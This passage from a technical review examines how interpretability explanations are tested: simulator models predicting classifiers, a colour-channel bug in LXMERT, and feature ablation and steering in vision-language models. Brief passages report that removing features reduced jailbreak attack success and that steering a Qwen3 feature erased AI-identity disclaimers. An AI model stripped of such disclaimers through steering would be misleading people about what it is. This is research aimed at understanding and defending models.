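The simulators were GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. Each simulator first received a description of the task and, in some conditions, the most important concepts for each class. It then saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicted the classifier's output on 20 new texts without any explanation. Withholding explanations at this stage prevents the kind of leak that was possible in MultiViz, because the simulator has to apply what it has learned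 to new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts.

When the prompt contained the real class names, GPT-4o-mini did no better with concepts than without them. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was solving the task without using the concepts. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the instructions described GPT-4o-mini as a classifier that had to predict the class of each text, with no mention of another model.

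The researchers therefore added conditions in which "surgeon" became "Class_0" and the other occupations got similar codes. Recognising a surgeon's biography is then not enough for a simulator to give the right code. In these conditions, concepts clearly helped, and the researchers could rank the methods. Across all settings, non-negative matrix factorisation came first, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Two other methods did worse than giving no explanation.

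### The replication

In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with six collections of texts and four other simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two other kinds of explanation. Every prompt described the task and listed the classes, and the rest varied:

| Prompt | Concepts for each class | 20 texts with predictions | Explanation of those predictions |
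|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (baseline) | no | no | none |
| B2 (baseline) | no | yes | none |
| C1 | yes | no | none |
| C2 | yes | yes | none |
| C3 | yes | yes | concepts |
| A | no | yes | attributions of words |
| R | no | yes | written rationale |

The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. With real class names, concepts generally improved the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi by only one to three points over the matching baseline. Attributions made a statistically significant difference only for Qwen, and rationales made no significant difference for any of the three. Llama, the weakest simulator, did worse with explanations than without them.

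#### Scores without any explanation

B1 was the condition in which simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was right on half of the texts, so the formula above becomes

0.7 = 0.5 · c + 0.5 · e

Even if the simulator predicted all of the classifier's correct answers (c = 1), it must have predicted 40% of the classifier's mistakes. If it predicted only 90% of the correct answers, it must have predicted 50% of the mistakes.

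Ambiguous texts probably explain much of this. For the biographies, the researchers deliberately chose occupations that the classifier often confused with one another, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. Some labels in the datasets may also be wrong, so that a sensible answer counts as a mistake for both the classifier and the simulator. Correctly predicting a model's mistakes does not prove that the simulator understood an explanation, so the reported success on LXMERT's mistakes is weaker evidence than it seems.

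Film reviews from IMDB produced the opposite pattern. With class names alone, every simulator gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. But with any of the prompts, the simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. They were judging the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers, which was detectable because the sample was split evenly between the classifier's correct and wrong predictions. On an ordinary sample, a good classifier is nearly always right, so the same behaviour would have looked like excellent simulation.

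#### Two descriptions of a dentist

If simulators used the concepts, better descriptions should lead to better predictions. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" was described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified, registry" and counted in favour of the class. Another method, singular value decomposition, produced "Scholarship, scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against "dentist" and in favour of "physician". The first description is apt, while the second seems to direct attention to the wrong thing. Yet both methods scored 0.712 when averaged over the three concept prompts.

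The classifier may treat academic vocabulary as evidence against "dentist", as the second description says, and a simulator given this information could predict some of the classifier's mistakes. The equal scores show only that the difference between the descriptions didn't affect how well the simulator predicted, since it had already learned what a dentist is.

Poché and colleagues propose that simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task, and that explanations change their predictions only slightly. As evidence, they found that predictions under different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time. Explanations also helped most on a dataset of emotions with classes as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where solving the task directly was harder.

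In a separate test, the researchers explicitly told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, and this generally lowered the scores. This suggests that the simulators may have been unable to use the explanations, rather than just ignoring them. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A larger model that reasoned first might learn more from the same concepts.

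#### Hidden class names reward a different shortcut

The replication also raises doubts about the conditions with coded class names, which had provided the best evidence that concepts help. Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each "concept" was the name of a class. For example, the concept given for the prediction "surgeon" was "surgeon", which contains no information about how the classifier works.

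With real class names in the prompt, this baseline's score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002. With coded names, it beat every method, leading no explanation by 0.138 and sparse autoencoders, the closest competitor, by 0.022. A simulator told that Class_0 goes with "surgeon" can decode the name and solve the task as it would with real names.

Real concepts can provide the same key. "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies a class of dentists almost as clearly as the word "dentist". The autoencoder's concepts improved on no explanation by about 0.116 and the key alone by 0.138, so the whole benefit of the concepts could have come from decoding the class names, although the experiment doesn't show that it did. Removing class names from the descriptions would not help much, because synonyms and related words identify a class too.

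### What carries over to people and images

The arithmetic applies to any simulator and any kind of input. The problem with hidden class names also applies to people, who can decode a class as easily as programs can.

Wong and colleagues showed workers five features of an unnamed class, but a worker could have guessed that the class was "quill" and looked for a quill instead of comparing textures. A test equivalent to the class-name baseline would give other workers only the word "quill" and measure how often they chose the right photograph. If they did as well as the workers who saw the features, the 63% for sparse layers would show that the features identify the class, but not that they convey anything more about the model. Sparse layers would still have an advantage over dense ones, whose features did not let people identify the class.

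It is less clear whether people neglect explanations as much as the language-model simulators did. The MultiViz participants evidently used the display, because their scores depended on what it contained. The Mechanical Turk workers who saw heatmaps behaved more like the simulators.

People may also share fewer of the model's mistakes. Language models and text classifiers learn from similar texts, whereas LXMERT depends on an object detector that can overlook things any person would notice. If so, people without an explanation would score close to, but not above, the model's accuracy on questions with clear answers. Only testing a group without explanations could settle this. The ranking of methods would also need testing with people, since Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that human participants would produce the same ranking as their simulators.

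### An experiment to isolate the names

None of these controls shows whether a feature's name helps because it is the right name for that feature. A related experiment with written explanations suggests a way to test this. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how a language model would answer a second question about a passage after seeing the model's answer to a first question. Also showing GPT-5-mini the step-by-step reasoning behind Llama's first answer improved its exact predictions of Llama's second answer by 24.0 percentage points. But the same reasoning also improved its predictions of two other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points.

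Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, and a smaller part was specific to Llama. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help to predict the answers of any model that reads carefully. Using an explanation from a different model controls for information that is not specific to the model being predicted.

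For features, the corresponding control is to label a feature with a name that correctly describes a different one. The participants would have to be people who have never seen the features' examples. They would see the photograph, the question and four options, and under each option the names and weights of the features with the largest weights for it. Because features are listed for all four options, the display does not depend on the model's answer. It must also leave out the features' activations on this photograph, or participants could calculate the answer from the activations and weights without reading the names. Without the activations, they have to look at the photograph and use only the names to judge which features are active.

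One group would see the true names, another would see the same names shuffled among the features, and a third would see only "feature 1", "feature 2" and so on. With the invented weights from the earlier example, two of the features would look like this:

| True name | Shuffled name | No name | Weight for "granite" | Weight for "wood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark, glossy surface | visible grain | feature 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
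| visible grain | dark, glossy surface | feature 2 | −0.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose a photograph shows a counter of dark, varnished wood, and the model answers "granite". People given the true names see a dark, glossy surface, find that it favours "granite", and predict the mistake. With shuffled names, the same surface seems to favour "wood", so people wrongly predict "wood". People given no names can only answer the question themselves, and they also choose "wood".

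Another photograph shows a counter of pale, unvarnished oak, and the model correctly answers "wood". The true names again lead to the right prediction, and so does answering the question without names. But when the names are shuffled, visible grain seems to favour "granite", so anyone who trusts the names will predict the wrong answer.

Shuffled names are not enough as a control because, as the second photograph shows, they can mislead people. If people predict better with true names than with shuffled ones, this might be only because the false names do harm. If they also predict better with true names than with no names, they have learned something useful from the true names. If they predict better with shuffled names than with no names, the words help regardless of which feature they belong to, perhaps because they draw attention to surfaces and materials.

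The weights have to come from the layer that produces the answers, and half of the inputs should be ones that the model gets wrong. Names should be swapped only with names of the same kind, because participants would soon notice if "asks about material" had a large weight for "blue", and would stop trusting the display. Each participant should see each photograph only once, with the conditions rotated so that every photograph appears equally often in each condition.

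Finally, the experiment would have to be much larger than the MultiViz study, which had 60 predictions per condition. A simple comparison needs about 350 independent predictions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. It needs more if each person makes many predictions. Researchers could first run the test on language models, at little cost, to find names and questions for which the conditions differ at all.

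## Does acting on a named feature confirm its name?

People can agree on a feature's name, and even predict answers with it, without knowing whether the feature does what the name suggests. Intervening on the model or its data is a stronger test. If a feature of LXMERT is rightly named "asks about colour", removing it, or retraining the model on the inputs that activate it, should change the model's answers to questions about colour but barely change its answers to questions about numbers or sports. The second condition is necessary because any serious damage to a model will change its answers about colour.

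Changing the input, for instance by editing one attribute of a picture, tests what activates a feature, while changing the feature itself tests how it affects the answer. In the last layer, a single change to a feature gives little evidence about its name. In the invented kitchen example, setting the feature "dark, glossy surface" from 2.0 to 0 lowers the score of "granite" from 2.5 to −0.5 and raises that of "wood" from 0.3 to 1.3, so the answer changes. This result follows from the weights and would be the same if the feature were called "piano". To test the name, researchers have to check whether the answers that change are the ones they would expect from the name.

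### LXMERT's trouble with blue

Liang and colleagues fitted a linear model that used the size of each decision-level feature to predict whether LXMERT would answer a question wrongly, then picked the five features most strongly linked to errors. Three people inspected these features with the MultiViz display and found that two of the five consistently responded to questions about colour.

LXMERT was especially bad at blue. Among questions where either the correct answer or the model's answer was "blue", it was right only 5.5% of the time, and these mistakes made up 8.8% of all its errors. Selecting questions this way lowers accuracy somewhat, because it includes both the blue things the model missed and the other things it wrongly called blue, but this effect is far too small to explain a score of 5.5%. A model that recognised 75% of blue things, and was right 75% of the times it answered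 "blue", would score 60%.

Liang and colleagues then tried to repair the model. They chose 500 of the 50,000 questions they had set aside, taking those on which the two colour features had the largest values, positive or negative, and retrained LXMERT's last layer on them. For comparison, they also retrained it on sets of 500 questions chosen in other ways. They repeated each version ten times and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on about 60,000 other questions, of which 1,729 were blue-related.

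| How they chose the 500 examples | Blue-related questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Where the model was least certain | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Two features not about colour | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| One colour feature, one other | +27.5 | +1.0 |
| Two colour features | +30.5 | +1.2 |

Choosing uncertain examples didn't help because LXMERT made its colour mistakes with high certainty.

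Most of the overall gain also came from these 1,729 questions. An increase of 30.5 points on them is about 530 more correct answers, which accounts for 0.9 points of the overall gain of 1.2. The remaining 0.3 points roughly match the gain from random examples, so the retraining did not noticeably harm other answers.

This is good evidence for the name "colour", since examples chosen by other error-linked or unrelated criteria hardly helped. But it is evidence about what activates the features, not what they do, because the retraining could change every weight in the last layer. Setting the two features to zero and checking which answers changed would have tested their effect directly. It would also have been useful to compare the results with those from 500 questions containing the word "color". Those questions might have worked just as well, in which case the features' contribution was to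 reveal that colour was the problem.

### Where was the fault?

The researchers then read the source code of the whole pipeline and found a bug in the popular Hugging Face version of LXMERT. The code that prepares images for the object detector swapped the order of the colour channels.

A pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. If a program reads them in reverse order, orange (255, 165, 0) becomes a bright blue (0, 165, 255), and that blue becomes orange. White, grey, black and pure green stay the same. The swap between orange and blue fits the published examples, in which LXMERT answered "orange" for something blue and "blue" for something orange.

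Liang and colleagues say the toolkit succeeded both in identifying the concept, colour, and in locating the bug "at prediction and not unimodal perception". The bug supports the name but contradicts the location, because the colours were already wrong before the photograph reached the object detector, let alone LXMERT's last layer. The paper elsewhere defines a perception error as a failure to recognise something within one modality, and mistaking blue for orange fits that definition.

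The display could not have shown whether the detector registered a blue umbrella as blue or as orange, because its highlights only mark which part of the photograph mattered. If the right object is highlighted and the answer is wrong, the mistake seems to happen after detection, even if the detector registered the wrong color.

The success of retraining the last layer doesn't show that the fault was in that layer either. The channels are swapped consistently, so the features can still distinguish blue from orange, and a later layer can learn to exchange the two answers. If the repair worked this way, it trained LXMERT to compensate for the bug, and correcting the images later would have caused new mistakes. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the corrected pipeline, so it is unclear how many of the errors the swapped channels caused.

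### Sorting errors by stage

The same problem affects a larger study in which Liang and colleagues asked people to sort a model's mistakes into three kinds. In a perception error, the model fails to recognise something in the image or the text. In an interaction error, it fails to connect the two correctly, for example by linking "creamy" with a piece of carrot. In a prediction error, it does both correctly but still gives the wrong answer.

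People sorted 23 of LXMERT's mistakes on VQA 2.0 and ten mistakes by CNN+LSTM+SA on CLEVR. For each model, five people saw the full MultiViz display and could request the mixed derivative for any word. Five others saw only the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer.

| Model and display | Agreement (alpha) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no display | 0.14 | 2.15 |
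| LXMERT, MultiViz | 0.60 | 4.21 |
| CNN+LSTM+SA, no display | 0.05 | 2.72 |
| CNN+LSTM+SA, MultiViz | 0.67 | 4.12 |

The display clearly made people more consistent, but as in the naming study, there were no correct answers to check theirs against. In one case, the detector had drawn a box around a pizza and the mixed derivative linked it to the word "pizza", so all five people called the mistake a prediction error. By the same reasoning, they would also call it a prediction error if the detector registered a blue umbrella as orange.

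On average, people attributed 8.8 of LXMERT's 23 mistakes to perception, 6.8 to interaction and 7.4 to prediction. The colour bug suggests that some of the mistakes attributed to prediction were really perception mistakes. Researchers could measure how often this happens by introducing faults on purpose, such as swapped colour channels or a damaged last layer, and asking people to locate them.

### Testing a name by changing the input

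Wong and colleagues used features to predict how a toxic-comment classifier would respond to a changed input. Its developers had retrained it to remove a bias in an earlier version, which treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong's team fitted a sparse decision layer to the retrained version and made word clouds of what activated each feature. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, and they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for features that counted against toxicity.

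If the word clouds were right, adding an identity word to a toxic comment should make the classifier judge it less toxic. Adding "christianity" changed the sparse classifier's verdict to harmless for 74.4% of the toxic comments it had recognised. This is a better test than asking people whether they agree on a name, because the prediction could have failed.

The percentage may exaggerate the size of the effect. In the three published examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, 0.52 to 0.48 and 0.51 to 0.45, and any score below 0.5 counts as harmless. If most comments were this close to the threshold, a small drop in score would change most verdicts. Wong and colleagues also don't report what happens after adding a neutral word such as "geography", so part of the effect might come from lengthening the comment.

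In a similar test on sentiment, they replaced a positive word that activated a feature with a word that pushed the same feature in the negative direction, so "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis". This changed the sparse classifier's prediction 73.1% of the time and the original classifier's 52.2%. The test is weaker evidence for the features, since "irritating" should make any competent classifier's prediction more negative.

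### Correcting concepts by hand

If a feature caused a mistake, setting it to zero should correct the answer. Wong and colleagues found that this worked for over 30% of the mistakes their sparse image classifier made on ImageNet. As the kitchen example showed, a corrected answer doesn't confirm what the feature stands for, so they also showed people artificial images that strongly activate a feature and asked whether the same pattern was visible in the photograph. People didn't know the correct class or the predicted one. They found the pattern of the wrong class's top feature in 70.7% of the misclassified photographs, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In most of these photographs, the feature seems to have responded to something that was there.

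In *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let people choose which concept to correct. Their classifier uses CLIP to score how well an image matches each word in a set, then adds up the weighted scores to choose a class. It mistook a bear for a dog, with "furry", "domestic" and "brown" as the strongest concepts. Setting "domestic" to zero produced the correct answer.

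In a study, 20 participants saw the four main concepts behind a model's mistake and picked the one that seemed most likely to be wrong. Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer 33% of the time, compared with 8% in a control labelled "random", which apparently used randomly selected concepts. It would help to know how often a random choice among the same four concepts would succeed. If exactly one of the four could correct each mistake, random choice would succeed 25% of the time, and the participants' 33% would be only a modest improvement.

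### Steering vision-language models

Since no single weight connects a sparse autoencoder's feature to the answer, researchers test its effect by steering: they set the feature to a chosen value and see what the model writes. (The method that uses steering to generate names cannot use the same output to confirm them.)

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* attached an autoencoder to the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA. When LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a short love poem, raising a "pencil" feature turned the poem into one about pencils. Lowering a "knife" feature for a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board made LLaVA first describe the knives as wooden utensils and then leave them out, though it kept mentioning the board and the strawberries.

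To measure the effect, the researchers asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word while they raised each of 1,000 features in turn. They used CLIP to compare the word with the images that normally activate the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so steering raised the score from about 28% to 76% of the way between these two values. The output was therefore usually related to what activates the feature. However, the score doesn't involve the feature's name, and the only evidence on side effects comes from examples such as the strawberries.

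Zhang and colleagues had less success with LLaVA-NeXT. They also used a white image and asked what was in it, but only 11 of 100 object features changed the answer at all. The other 89 names could still be right, since a feature might work only together with others or have little influence in that layer.

Adjusting a feature can also have the intended effect even when the feature's name doesn't describe that effect. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia, which was not shown on the accompanying map. Raising a feature that responded to the word "Barcelona" on street signs removed the false answer, and so did raising one for "Los" on traffic signs, though neither word is related to Bolivia. Zhang and colleagues had chosen these features because they suspected that both made the model pay more attention to text in the image. If so, "text in the image" would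 describe their effect better than "Barcelona" does. But the researchers don't report raising unrelated features by the same amount, and doing that might also have disrupted the "yes".

### Removing a feature and measuring the damage

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, measured side effects more thoroughly. They removed one feature at a time from three vision-language models. If y is the list of activations at some point in the model and v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced y with

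y − (y · v)v

Removing the component of y = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The researchers did this at word positions but not at image patches, and in every layer so that the model could not reintroduce the feature later.

Removing a spatial feature named "above" from LLaVA-MORE lowered the model's accuracy on yes/no statements about where things are in a photograph by 15.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on general questions from VQA 2.0 and by 0.9 on statements about non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "made of". Removing the other leading spatial features lowered accuracy by 6 to 31 points on spatial statements and by at most 1.5 on general questions. In PaliGemma 2, removing features for reading text in images lowered accuracy on the matching kind of text by 10 to 28 points, again with little effect on general questions.

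A comparison of ways to select features in PaliGemma 2 shows why the general questions are needed:

| Features removed | Spatial statements | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Active more often on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Full selection method | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing the features in the middle row damaged the model's ability to answer questions of any kind, even though these features would look the most spatial if judged by spatial statements alone. The full method also requires that a feature's direction changed substantially when the language model learned to use images, and that the feature stays active when a neutral prompt replaces the spatial question.

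These results support the general name "spatial relation" better than the specific name "above". Batra and colleagues tested each feature on statements that strongly activate it and used non-spatial relations as the control. To support the specific name, they would also need to show that removing the "above" feature leaves "left of" intact.

A name may not carry over to another version of the same model. Removing the "right side of" feature lowered PaliGemma 2's accuracy by 30.6 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the version from before the last stage of training by only 2.1 points. Removing the "facing" feature raised the earlier version's accuracy by 3.3 points.

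A drop in unwanted behaviour needs the same scrutiny, because an attack also fails if the model can no longer write a coherent answer. When Batra and colleagues removed features linked to unsafe answers, attacks on PaliGemma 2 succeeded less often, by 18 to 28 points for the best feature in each category. For a minority of the candidate features, though, removal made the model's output collapse, and the researchers had to filter these out.

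Other side effects are harder to recognise as damage. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) steered models that write reports on chest X-rays. In one layer, 80 of the 500 features it examined reduced false findings but increased missed ones. Someone who measured only false findings might name such a feature "accuracy", although it may just make the model report less. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers vision-language models to decline unanswerable questions, checks for a similar trade-off by testing whether the models still answer answerable questions correctly.

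### Why a successful push can mislead

One reason for caution is that steering often sets a feature to values it never reaches on real inputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the language model Qwen3 that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Raising the feature should have made disclaimers more common, but at the highest setting they disappeared. At half that setting, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The name described the feature only around its normal values.

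Their study also shows that researchers can easily overlook damage. The usual checks for broken text, which detect loops and abnormal lengths, did not flag some outputs whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Pushing the activations in random directions also reduced the variety, so a fair control has to distort them by the same amount as the feature does.

Even a moderate push with exactly the expected result can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this a "dormant parallel pathway". A small invented network shows how it arises. Suppose a layer has three numbers p, q and r, and

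score(granite) = 2q + r

For a photograph of a glossy counter, (p, q, r) is (1, 0, 1), so the score is 1. For a matt counter, it is (0, 0, 0), and the score is 0. The number p tracks gloss but has no effect on the score, while q could affect the score but is 0 for every real photograph. Only r tracks gloss and also changes the answer.

A researcher proposes that the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) represents gloss. The activation along it is 0.71 for the glossy counter and 0 for the matt one, which fits the name. The researcher then raises the matt counter's activation to 0.71. The three numbers become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the score rises to 1, exactly as if the counter were glossy. But r has not changed, and the score rose only because the intervention gave q a value that it never has on a real photograph.

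Copying p and q separately from the glossy photograph exposes the problem, because the numbers become (1, 0, 0) and the score stays at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise notes that copying a complete state from a real input leaves the dormant part unchanged. It also warns that checking the size of a push is not enough, because the change along one direction is never larger than the full difference between two real inputs. In the example, the push is 0.71 long, and the two photographs differ by 1.41.

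Combining both kinds of intervention isn't enough to remove the problem. Researchers could edit a photograph to make a matt counter glossy, and check that the named feature and the score of "granite" both rise. They could then repeat the edit while holding the feature at its old value, and check that the score no longer rises. In the invented network, the proposed direction would pass both checks. The edit produces (1, 0, 1), and resetting the activation along the direction to 0 changes this to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives a score of 0. The rise disappears only because q again has a value that it never has on a real photograph. Holding p and q separately at their old values gives (0, 0, 1) and a score of 1, so the information about gloss reaches the answer through r alone.
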